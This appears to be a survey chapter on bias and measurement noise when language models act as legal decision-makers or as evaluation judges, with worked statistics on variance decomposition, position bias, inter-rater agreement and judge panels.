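The constant accounts for everything that the versions of one judgment have in common, such as the seriousness of the crime, so α measures the average effect of the changed fact. An α of 0.05 would mean a sentence about 5% longer.

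The 65 attributes have 161 values in total. One value of each attribute serves as the reference, which leaves 161 − 65 = 96 comparisons for each model. At a significance threshold of 10%, chance alone would produce about 9.6 significant results, and the probability of 20 or more would be about one in a thousand. By this test, 14 of the 15 models that ran at temperature zero were biased overall. The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent. They are not quite independent, because values of the same attribute share a reference, but the dependence would have to be very strong to explain so many positive results.

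The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one. When the defendant's sex mattered, women generally received shorter sentences, and when household registration mattered, people from rural areas tended to receive longer ones. Earlier research found both patterns in human courts. Sexual orientation also affected some models, although Chinese judgments rarely record it, so the models cannot have learned every bias from court records.

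Court level was among the attributes with the most bias. Higher courts usually handle more serious cases, so a model may treat the court as a clue to facts that the file omits. This is still an error when the file describes the crime in full, but it has a different cause from prejudice against a group.

Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones showed more bias. This makes sense if the human sentences depended on the same irrelevant facts, because a model that copies them well must also copy the bias. None of the models copied them very well, with an average error of about 65 months and an average percentage error of 219%. A sentence that is too short can be off by at most 100%, so the models must have imposed many sentences far longer than the real ones.

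Noisier models showed fewer statistically significant biases, as did the same models at a higher temperature. Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness may hide bias and that it may also reduce it. The first explanation is enough to account for the result, because if an attribute adds 3% to the average sentence, a test can detect this in a consistent model and miss it in a noisy one. Defendants would serve the extra 3% on average in either case.

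Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason at length before answering. Newer models in the sample were not clearly better than older ones, but the study predates the current generation of models. Its results concern Chinese criminal law and may not apply to other legal systems.

### The order of the evidence

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and a more recent model, GPT-5.2. They used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. The models read the two parts in either order, then rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. In about half the trials, they also gave a rating after the first part.

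In an earlier experiment with the same cases, 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, gave higher ratings of guilt when the incriminating part came last. GPT-4o showed a clear order effect, and GPT-5.2 a smaller one. Asking for an early rating also changed the final rating, though GPT-4o's pattern differed from the human one. Prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful deliberation or explicit justification did not reliably remove these effects.

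Each model judged 720 trials per prompt, or about 30 for each combination of case, order and rating procedure. That is plenty to establish how the models treat these six cases, but six cases are a small sample for estimating the general size of the effect. The result for early ratings is relevant to any system that works in stages, such as the American Arbitration Association's tool.

### Human inconsistency as a reason to use models

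People who favour AI in courts often answer concerns about biased software by pointing out that human judges are biased too, and they often cite the Israeli parole study. The legal scholar Chatziathanasiou (2022) argues in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that this evidence is too weak to justify using AI in courts. In the paper's hypothetical example, Israeli legislators respond to the study by handing parole decisions to an algorithm. If the order of cases or the judges' time management had produced the study's results, the algorithm would bring new risks without fixing anything.

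Chatziathanasiou also argues that exaggerating judges' faults damages the trust that courts need to stay independent. Far-right politicians in Germany have cited the supposed effect of hunger to demand less money for judges and harsher sentences. The article goes too far in concluding that the effect does not exist, since approvals still fall within sessions in the newer parole data. But its main argument does not depend on that conclusion, because nobody has established that hunger or fatigue is the cause.

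The strongest reply is that the case that human judges are inconsistent rests on evidence other than parole hearings. The 1981 sentencing survey found that federal judges disagreed widely about the same offenders. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, reviewed a wide range of experiments and field studies and concluded that the characteristics of judges and litigants affect rulings, and that judges sometimes rely on facts outside the record. Chatziathanasiou accepts that judges may be biased and that software may help.

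This reply establishes that there is a problem, but a model solves it only if its total error is lower than the judges'. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) tries to show that it is. GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced offenders in two invented cases that 123 retired judges had also decided. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were. The paper presents this as evidence that models can sentence more accurately, because a model closer to the average is probably closer to any plausible right answer.

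A model can be closer than the judges to their average sentence and still be less accurate. Suppose three judges give 4, 6 and 8 years, and a model gives 7. The judges' sentences are on average 1.33 years from their mean of 6, and the model's is 1 year from it. But if the right sentence is 4 years, the judges are off by 2 years on average and the model by 3. Closeness to the average is evidence of accuracy only if the judges' errors roughly cancel out, which they don't when the judges share a bias.

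Lower noise can also overstate the improvement in accuracy. Suppose that three judges' average sentences are 4, 6 and 8 years, and the right average is 6. If a court assigns cases to them at random, the average squared error from harshness or leniency is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. If it gives all the cases to one of the three, chosen at random, the expected squared error is still 2.67. The disagreement disappears, but every defendant now faces the same judge's harshness or leniency. A court that adopts a single model is in a similar position. The 96-point spread that Rizner and Krzus found suggests that the choice of model can matter a great deal. The court reduces its expected error only if it can find a model with smaller errors than its judges, or average several models whose errors differ.

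Using a single system has the advantage that testers can examine it thoroughly and correct a fault for everyone at once. But Posner would rather have a person decide the closest cases, and "flip the coin so we can argue about it", than leave them to a model.

For now, a person usually decides legal cases. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging practice in which models help write judicial opinions while the judge keeps control of the decision and responsibility for it. The University of Chicago Law School's report cites surveys in which most federal judges said they used AI tools in some way. One appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy and disclosed this in an opinion, though the answer did not decide the appeal.

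Human control protects the parties only if the person is willing to depart from the draft. Chatziathanasiou notes that people may trust a machine's recommendation too much, and cites research in which warnings did little to prevent this. None of the experiments described here tested the American Arbitration Association's tool. A test could swap the order of the two sides' submissions. Comparing the model's draft awards under each order would show whether order affects the model, and comparing the final awards would show how much of that effect the human arbitrators remove.

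## Dividing the error of a whole evaluation among its sources

The tests described so far change one factor at a time, such as the order of two answers or the sex of a defendant. A benchmark score depends on many choices, including the questions, the wording of the judge's instructions, the judge and its temperature, and the number of runs. Other reasonable choices would have produced a different score, but a leaderboard's error bar usually reflects only one or two of these sources of variation.

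*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) proposes Total Evaluation Error, a framework for measuring together the error that comes from the items (each usually a question with one model's answer), the prompt wording, the judge, the temperature and repeated calls. The method comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to work out how much a test result depends on the rater or the occasion. The researcher first runs a pilot in which every judge scores every item under every wording, then estimates how much variance each source contributes. The researcher can use those estimates to calculate how precise a different design would be before paying to run it.

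The framework also includes interactions, which are effects of particular combinations. Suppose two judges decide whether the same answers are safe, using two wordings of the instructions:

| Share judged safe | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90% | 94% | **92%** |
| Judge B | 94% | 90% | **92%** |
| **Average** | **92%** | **92%** | **92%** |

The two judges are equally strict on average, and so are the two prompt wordings, but every combination of judge and wording is two points off. This is a prompt × judge interaction. An item × judge interaction arises when judges disagree about which items deserve higher scores, as with pattern noise among human judges. A judge's general harshness, or level noise, has a separate term.

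### The variance of an average score

A simpler version of the calculation leaves out prompt wording and temperature. If *k* judges each score *n* items *r* times, the variance of the average score is

σ²(item)/*n* + σ²(judge)/*k* + σ²(item × judge)/(*nk*) + σ²(run)/(*nkr*)

Each variance is divided by the number of separate draws from that source. A harsh judge is harsh on all *n* items, so only adding judges can average out the harshness. Run-to-run noise is new on every call, so it averages out as the total number of calls grows.

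Suppose the four variances are 0.20, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10, in the order of the formula, and the benchmark has 500 items. The standard error is the square root of the total variance:

| Design | Item | Judge | Item × judge | Run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 1 run | 0.00040 | 0.02000 | 0.00012 | 0.00020 | **0.144** |
| 1 judge, 10 runs | 0.00040 | 0.02000 | 0.00012 | 0.00002 | **0.143** |
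| 5 judges, 1 run each | 0.00040 | 0.00400 | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | **0.067** |

The judge variance is the smallest of the four before averaging, but it makes up 97% of the total in the first design because that design averages over only one judge. Using five judges takes 2,000 extra calls and cuts the standard error by more than half, while using ten runs takes 4,500 extra calls and barely reduces it. Even with unlimited items, a single judge would leave a standard error of 0.141. A low rerun flip rate shows only that the last term, the variance between runs, is small.

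The usual error bar leaves out the error from one judge's harshness, which shifts all the scores together and so adds nothing to their spread. It is the standard deviation of the 500 scores divided by √500, here √(0.36/500), or 0.027. If the aim is to estimate the average score that judges of this kind would give, a 95% interval based on 0.027 contains the right value only about 28% of the time. With 2,000 items, this falls to about 15%, because the interval narrows around one judge's average score.

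The gain from using five judges depends on the assumption that they do not share errors. If every judge also overrates the answers by 0.10, the typical error (the square root of bias² plus variance) is 0.175 with one judge and 0.120 with five, a much smaller improvement than in the table. Like any noise audit, the pilot would not reveal an error that all the judges share. Yang and colleagues therefore measure independence, using the accuracy gained from a jury of judges and the correlation between the judges' errors.

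### Where the error came from in a safety benchmark

Messing's main example is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which funded the work. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, answered 36 prompts, and removing three refusals left 141 answers. Three judges each classified every answer as safe or unsafe eight times under each of five wordings of the instructions. They rated about 94% of answers safe and disagreed mostly about the rest.

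| Source | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4% |
| Any other single source | under 5% |

Prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%, but its interaction with the judge contributed 12.4%, much as in the example of the two judges and two wordings. Repeated calls also contributed less than 0.5%, because the average includes so many of them.

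These shares can guide spending. Doubling the number of judges would halve the three terms that involve a judge and cut the standard error by about 20%, while doubling the number of items would cut it by about 10%. Messing projected that three judges with three wordings would have a standard error 49% lower than one judge with one wording, at nine times the cost. Running all the combinations would cost 120 times as much as the basic design and lower the standard error by only another 5%.

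The largest source of error varies with the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for 2.7%. Messing had excluded a fifth wording that did not ask for a letter. As a result of that omission, many responses were cut off before they gave an answer, and counting them as wrong would have raised the share from prompt wording to 70%. A source's share of the variance therefore depends on which alternatives the researcher considers reasonable, and one careless prompt can account for most of it.

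Averaging also brought verdicts closer to people's. On 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a single judge that scored each answer on a five-point scale agreed with the human voter 67.0% of the time, while the average of three judges and five wordings agreed 72.5% of the time. When the judges compared the answers directly, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%. The averages used 15 calls per comparison instead of one, so some of the gain may come from less run-to-run noise rather than from the variety of judges.

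Developers can exploit the noise that remains. Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before the model's launch. If 27 versions are equally good, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. Messing projected that, with 3,464 votes or verdicts per model, this advantage would be 10 points on the Elo rating scale with human voters, 41 with one judge and one wording, and 7 with three judges and five wordings. Collecting more votes averages out differences between voters, but a single judge's preferences remain however many verdicts it gives.

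The framework has several acknowledged gaps. It does not separate the variation caused by a model's written reasoning, and the demonstrations use only English tasks and models accessed through providers' interfaces. It measures reliability, so it cannot establish whether a judge is correct or whether the items cover the subject. For example, a toxicity benchmark with no coded hate speech could give a precise but incomplete result. Variances also cannot predict how accurate a majority vote will be. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) points out that this accuracy depends on how often the calls split evenly and whether they lean towards the right answer.

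For leaderboards, the most serious omission is the interaction between the judge and the model under test. Unlike equal harshness towards every model, a judge's preference for its own answers changes the ranking.

### When the judge is a random draw and when it is the instrument

In the 500-item example, one judge and one run gave a standard error of 0.144, while the usual method gave 0.027. Each is correct for a different kind of claim. If a claim should still hold after someone replaces the judge, as with "Our model's answers are 94% safe", the judge counts as a random draw from those that could have done the job, and the standard error is 0.144. The 0.027 figure applies when the claim is about the judge itself, because the judge is then a fixed instrument and its harshness is part of what the score means.

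A company that uses one judge to approve every software release may only want to know how the next version would score with that judge. If so, 0.027 is the right figure. An arbitration service that relies on one model should also treat that model as fixed, because the parties will face its biases regardless of how other models behave on average. But a judge stays fixed only as long as its version doesn't change. Messing notes that the code for MT-Bench did not specify which version of GPT-4 to use as judge, so the same benchmark could use different judges at different times.

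A fixed panel lies between these two cases. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, define the right score as the average that a panel of *K* judges would give. If a tester draws *k* of them at random, the judge term is

σ²(judge)/*k* × (*K* − *k*)/(*K* − 1)

The error from the choice of judges falls to zero when the tester uses the whole panel. In the 500-item example, five judges with one run each give a standard error of 0.022 when estimating that panel's average, and 0.067 when estimating the average across judges in general. Any bias that all five share stays in the panel's average.

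Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and also judge all the answers. They estimated the judges' effects separately for each contestant, which captures the judge-contestant interaction missing from Messing's framework. The interaction was large: Gemini 3 Flash led Qwen 2.5 7B by 2.7 points out of 10 when Gemini judged, but the two tied when Qwen judged. Four of the five models came first or tied for first under at least one judge.

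The proposed remedy is to have the judges take turns, each scoring an equal share of the answers, so that their average differences cancel out. This requires no more calls than using a single judge. In simulations with five calls per question, the top model differed from the full panel's choice 51% of the time with a single judge and 20% of the time with judges taking turns.

Messing classes judges as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately, but calculates intervals that allow for new judges. As Messing acknowledges, this makes the intervals too wide for a fixed panel. They may also be too narrow for judges in general, because Messing calculates the variance among the three judges by dividing by three, which is correct for those three but underestimates the variance in a larger population. Dividing by two would raise the judges' share from 44% to about 54%.

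A bigger problem is that three judges give very little information about a population of judges. Even if judges' average scores follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for their variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it. Researchers also tend to pick a few well-known models rather than sample at random, and it is unclear what population those models represent.

### A registered audit with fixed alternatives

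Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, limit their conclusions to a declared list of alternative evaluation choices, which avoids the question of a wider population. They call the choices behind a score its evaluation contract: the scoring method, the version of the answer key, the threshold for a positive decision, the output format and the language of the prompt. They change one choice at a time and check whether two systems swap ranks. Where possible, they keep the systems' outputs fixed, so any change in rank must come from the evaluation.

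One comparison involved two systems that extract relationships between people, places and other entities from documents. On the measure of interest, the first system led by 3.1 points under the original answer key and trailed by 0.5 under a corrected one. A 0.5-point difference is small enough to count as a tie, so it is safer to conclude only that the first system's lead disappeared.

The audit also covered three small open-weight judges, which scored 2,000 German-to-English translations from 16 systems. Lu and colleagues ran each judge five times and measured how far single runs and five-run majority votes varied around the judge's temperature-zero verdicts:

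| Judge | Standard deviation, one run | Standard deviation, five-run vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.072 | 0.058 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.346 | 0.274 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the judge's identity and its sampling randomness are separate components of noise. Llama's run-to-run noise was almost five times Qwen's, so a formula that assumes the same run variance for all judges would fit neither well. Under the formula, averaging five independent runs should reduce a standard deviation by 55%, but the majority votes reduced it by only 19% to 32%. A majority vote works differently from an average, and no number of votes can remove a consistent difference between a judge's sampled verdicts and its temperature-zero verdict.

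Combining the three judges made the ranking more stable. Of the 120 system pairs, 9 had an unstable order with the combined judges, against 13 to 15 with a single judge. But the combined ranking was no closer to the human one. Its rank correlation with human scores was 0.70, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the individual judges.

The audit is "registered" only in a limited sense, because some of the data already existed when Lu and colleagues fixed their analysis plan on 3 October 2026. They logged 147 later amendments, and the log is still useful because it records failures and corrections. For example, an earlier analysis had found no unstable pairs for the combined judges, but only because of how the resampling treated each system's average.

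### Separating the answer from the judge

When scores vary, the answers may differ in quality or the judge may be applying its scale differently. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separate the two with a method from educational testing. Item response theory estimates a pupil's ability and the properties of each exam question from the same set of results. Here an answer takes the place of the pupil, and each version of the judge's prompt takes the place of a question:

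probability of a score of *k* or higher = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

θ is the quality of the answer and is the same for every prompt. βₖ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of scoring at least *k*, and α is how sharply the prompt separates better answers from worse ones. Suppose θ = 1, α = 2 and β₄ = 0.5. The answer then has a 73% chance of scoring 4 or more. If a reworded prompt raises β₄ to 1, the chance falls to 50%. Since θ has not changed, the model attributes the fall to the prompt.

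The researchers gave seven judges each prompt in its original form and in three versions with trivial changes (typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms). They then calculated two measures of stability:

- **Prompt consistency** (*C*ᵥ) starts from how much estimated quality varies among answers with the same score. The researchers calculate this for each version of the prompt, then divide the standard deviation of the results by their mean. A value below 0.10 counts as stable.
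- **Marginal reliability** (ρ) is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. A value of at least 0.70 counts as reliable.

Across 14 criteria for text, such as fluency and helpfulness, only 15 of the 98 combinations of judge and criterion met both thresholds. None of the 42 combinations for images did.

The two faults need different fixes. In tests on chatbot conversations, a more detailed rubric improved prompt consistency for all seven judges, though sometimes only slightly. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised average reliability from 0.80 to 0.93 on the three criteria tested, but a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had less predictable effects. According to Choi and colleagues' slides on the work, adding this request to the detailed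 rubric improved *C*ᵥ from 0.16 to 0.06 for Llama 4 Maverick but worsened it from 0.15 to 0.33 for GPT-4o mini.

Both measures can miss important faults. If a new wording lowered every score by exactly one point, the same answers would still be grouped together, so *C*ᵥ would be zero. And because Choi and colleagues estimate θ from the judge's own scores, it reflects whatever the judge consistently rewards. A judge that scored answers only by their length could have excellent marginal reliability. The image judges come close to this, with reliability between 0.80 and 0.96 but a correlation with human ratings close to zero.

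## Audits of many judges, and how noise can look like bias

Choi and colleagues found that their image judges were reliable but hardly agreed with people. Norman and colleagues found a similar problem in text judges. Their 21 judges came from nine providers and ranged from small open-weight models to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The judges made about 541,000 judgments, all at temperature zero.

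### Repeatable judges with a position bias

The study kept three questions apart. An agreement protocol compared one verdict per item with the benchmark's own label. A consistency protocol repeated each item and swapped the answers, and a bias audit measured preferences for position and length. The items came from three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that human experts had judged by preference
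- JudgeBench, with 350 items labelled for objective correctness
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer

On MT-Bench, 15 of the 17 judges in the consistency protocol had a test-retest reliability (Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs) above 0.9. Four of the judges show how little this says about position:

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Verdicts that changed after a swap | Position bias |
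|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.004 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.020 |

Qwen was the most repeatable judge in the study and also had the largest position bias. MiniMax changed its verdict almost as often when the order of the answers was swapped, but had hardly any overall preference for either position.

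The size of Qwen's bias is less certain than its rank. The published figure of 0.192 is probably the net preference itself, about 19 percentage points, unless Qwen declared a great many ties. Taken literally, 0.192 would mean a net preference of 38 points, but a net preference cannot exceed the share of verdicts that change after a swap, which was 18.9%.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Like Krippendorff's alpha, Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

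κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a judge passes 75% of answers and a human passes 70%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would pass 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of answers and both would fail 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, so they would agree on 60%. If they agree on 80%, then κ = (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50, which means they reached half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

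On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement with the experts was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, the highest of any judge, was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance explains only part of it. If the three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78.

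The rest of the gap seems to come from ties. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie, and kappa apparently includes them. In the original MT-Bench data, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them. Correcting the 66% for chance gives a kappa of 0.49. Of this 36-point gap, about 19 points come from leaving out ties and 17 from the chance correction. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the average gap was about 10 points, close to what the chance correction alone would produce.

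Like alpha, kappa can be very low when one label is far more common than the others, even if the raters almost always agree. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because 91 of 100 items in one of its validation sets had the same human label.

### Rankings that change with the benchmark

Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but near the bottom on JudgeBench, a drop of 14 places according to the study's abstract and 15 according to one of its tables. About half of the judges moved four or more places between benchmarks. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks.

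Some of these changes in rank mean little, because the kappas on MT-Bench range only from 0.38 to 0.51. Neighbouring judges differ by less than 0.01 on average, while the sampling error of a single kappa is roughly 0.015, so a judge could move several places on a different sample of questions. On JudgeBench, the same judges' kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama's low rank reflects a real weakness. Its raw agreement fell from 84% on MT-Bench to 66%. A developer who chose a judge for its agreement with people's preferences could end up with a poor judge of correctness.

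Harder material also made most judges more sensitive to order. The median share of verdicts that changed after a swap rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 13% to 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly more stable, presumably because the JudgeBench items were not hard for them.

The study used one prompt template and English text only, and it switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning. The same judges might do better with reasoning allowed.

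### Subtracting the baseline flip rate

A swap test also reruns the judge, so the tester has to subtract the baseline flip rate from the swap test's flip rate. Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 10% of items when given identical input twice, and on 14% when the order of the answers is swapped. Only the extra 4 points are evidence of position bias, because noise alone would account for the other 10.

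The figures for Qwen and MiniMax are enough for a rough version of this correction. MiniMax's individual runs matched the majority of its three runs 94.3% of the time, so two runs differed on about 11% of items. Two Qwen runs differed on about 1%. After subtracting these rates, position accounts for roughly 18 points of Qwen's 18.9% but only about 7 points of MiniMax's 18.1%. Most of MiniMax's changes were therefore noise, although the two judges looked about equally sensitive to order before the correction.

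The excess shows that position matters, but not how much. An excess of 4 points could mean that position decides 4% of pairs outright and has no effect on the others. It could also mean that position shifts an answer's chance of winning by 40 points in a quarter of the pairs, since the excess for each pair is the square of the shift (0.4² × 25% = 4%). With 500 items, the margin of error on the excess is about 4 points.

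Without reruns, a tester can draw a firm conclusion only from reversal rates above the most that noise alone can produce (50%, or 67% with ties). In *Who Judges Matters*, Gemma 2 reversed 78.8% of its verdicts after a swap, about the rate expected from a judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time (0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79). Llama 3.1 reversed 47% and Qwen 2.5 reversed 42%, which could come from noise, position or both.

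Used alone, Gemma disagreed with a balanced panel of four model families on 58.3% of comparisons. Most of this disagreement probably came from Gemma's position bias, though a reader could mistake it for extreme favouritism towards Gemma's own family.

A bias can even make a judge more repeatable. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a study of judges for software tasks, found that several irrelevant cues in the prompt made the judge more consistent than it was without them. If a cue settles cases that the judge would otherwise decide almost at random, the verdicts become more consistent but no more accurate.

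### When typing errors look like prejudice

"Noise" can also mean flaws in the text being judged, such as typos. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such noise changes how much social bias a judge finds. Developers use LLM judges to count how often a model's answers lean towards a stereotype, and much of what people write online is full of mistakes.

Each of the 3,822 test items contained a situation and a loaded question about two named people. For example, two employees were working a double shift, one was exhausted by noon, and the question was who lacked stamina. A model wrote a free-form response, and the judge decided whether the response supported the first person, the second person or neither.

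The researchers then damaged the responses in five ways without changing their content:

- typing errors
- informal spelling, such as "u" for "you", with fillers like "lol"
- missing punctuation and capitals
- a colloquial version of the informal text, with particles such as "lah" from Singapore English in place of the fillers
- the first three combined

They applied each kind at several strengths and considered a setting of 0.3 closest to real user text. At that setting, these shares of verdicts differed from the judge's verdict on the clean text:

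| Damage to the text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-5.4 | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 10.7% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Informal spelling | 10.6% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Missing punctuation | 4.3% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Colloquial version | 12.0% | 4.5% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| First three combined | 12.3% | 6.3% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

Typos changed more verdicts from "neither" to one of the two people than the reverse. The counts were 240 and 2 for Llama, 112 and 20 for Qwen, 31 and 9 for Gemma, and 30 and 24 for GPT-5.4. Llama had found a leaning in about 45% of the clean responses, and typos alone would raise that to 51%. Someone comparing two chatbots could therefore conclude that the one with more typos was more prejudiced.

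The items came from only 42 question templates, but with combined noise, Llama's new leanings outnumbered its lost ones in 41 of them, so a few odd questions do not explain the result. Across the four judges, new leanings were most common in questions about religion and disability and least common in those about gender.

Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand the whole response to conclude that it is neutral, but needs only a fragment to conclude that it takes a side. Alternatively, Llama may default to one option when the text is hard to read. Even on clean text, it chose the second person twice as often as the first, and with combined noise, 258 of its 288 new leanings were toward the second person. Reversing the two options would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not do so.

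The study compared each verdict on noisy text with a single verdict on the clean text. This is probably adequate for the three open-weight judges, because they ran without random sampling. For GPT-5.4, the study reports no rerun of the clean text. Its few verdict changes went almost equally in both directions, as they would with ordinary run-to-run variation, so typos may not have caused them.

The word "fabricates" is also stronger than the data support. Nobody checked whether the verdicts on the clean text were right, or whether the person the judge newly chose was the one the stereotype would target. The study does show that small judges are much more likely to find a leaning when the spelling gets worse.

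### Measuring the baseline before changing anything

MAWILE, a testing tool by Hassell and colleagues, first runs the judge several times on the unmodified items and records the usual verdict and how much the runs disagree. It then changes the judge's prompt, the rubric, the input to the system under test, or that system's output. A separate model checks that each rewritten version still means what it should, and the tool discards those that fail.

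The trials covered three judges and three datasets, with either Qwen3.8-Max or Kimi K3 writing the changes. On Search Arena, which compares answers from AI agents that search the web, the results with Qwen3.8-Max were:

| Judge | Verdict changed on an identical rerun | Verdict changed after an irrelevant edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.3% | 10.5% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.6% | 8.6% | 7.0 |
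| Gemma 3 4B | 0.3% | 16.0% | 15.7 |

DeepSeek is the least sensitive to irrelevant edits in the middle column, but Luna is the least sensitive after subtraction. When Kimi K3 wrote the edits, the two were almost level (5.3 for Luna and 5.5 for DeepSeek), so the data do not establish which is better. Gemma was by far the most repeatable of the three, but it was also the most sensitive to irrelevant edits.

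The differences are also approximate because the tool compares the verdict on an edited item with the judge's usual verdict, while the paper describes the rerun rate as disagreement among runs. When a judge seldom departs from its usual verdict, two runs disagree nearly twice as often as a single run departs from that verdict, so subtracting the rerun rate removes too much.

An average can also hide large individual errors. In the trial where DeepSeek scored conversations from 1 to 10, reordering the rubric's criteria lowered one item's average score from 9.5 to 2.0. The same judge missed every violation of a formatting requirement.

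The share of these deliberate errors that judges detect depends on which model wrote them. Switching between the two writing models changed this detection rate by 7.5 points on average, but changed the flip rate for irrelevant edits by only 0.5 points. Detection rates are therefore comparable between judges only if the judges were tested on the same errors.

### What a stronger judge fixes

The simplest response to these problems is to use a better judge. Yang and colleagues tested how much this helps, using four sizes of Qwen3 (1.7 to 32 billion parameters) and four successive releases of MiniMax M2.

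On LLMBar, the set of comparisons with superficially appealing wrong answers, Qwen3 1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts after a swap, and the MiniMax models changed 11.7% to 14.7%. The MiniMax models also had a much weaker preference for padded answers, but they still showed both biases. Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to change fewer verdicts after a swap (a correlation of −0.96).

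The true reduction in position bias is probably larger than these figures suggest. The Qwen models gave almost identical verdicts in repeated runs, so nearly all of the 32.0% must come from position. The MiniMax models' verdicts varied more between runs, so some of their remaining changes are likely to be noise.

Newer or larger judges were not always more accurate. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%, with a smaller but clear gain on human votes from Chatbot Arena. No other single increase in size or change of release made a reliable difference. Accuracy on paired comparisons changed by at most 2.2 points from one MiniMax release to the next.

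Length bias can also be larger in better judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, measured how much more often judges chose the longer answer than people did. The excess was 11.3 points for GPT-4o mini and 9.9 for Llama 3.3 70B, while the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4-mini chose longer answers slightly less often than people. Leaving out the three least valid judges raised the average excess from 4.7 to 6.5 points. When a judge guesses, it picks the longer answer about half the time, so noise can hide a bias as well as look like one.

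### Judges that make the same mistakes

Another response is to let several judges vote. This works well if their errors are unrelated. If each pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, then *n* judges reduce the variance of the average error only as much as a smaller number of independent judges would:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Repeated runs of one model are the worst case for voting because they tend to make the same errors. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the error correlation between runs on LLMBar was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen models, so five runs were equivalent to little more than one. For MiniMax it was 0.66 to 0.71, which makes five runs equivalent to about 1.3 to 1.4 independent ones. Qwen3 1.7B scored 46.3% with one run, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, but this is a poor test of voting because independent votes should lower the accuracy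 of a judge that is right less than half the time. The single-model juries taken together provide better evidence. A formula that assumed independence missed their accuracy on LLMBar by a median of 7.8 points, while one that included the correlation missed by 0.8.

Different models also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

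On the first task, the panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two related tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But Kohli could identify the best judge only because the right answers were available. For a developer without them, the average judge is a better comparison, and voting did improve on the average judge in the first task, which was right about 67.5% of the time.

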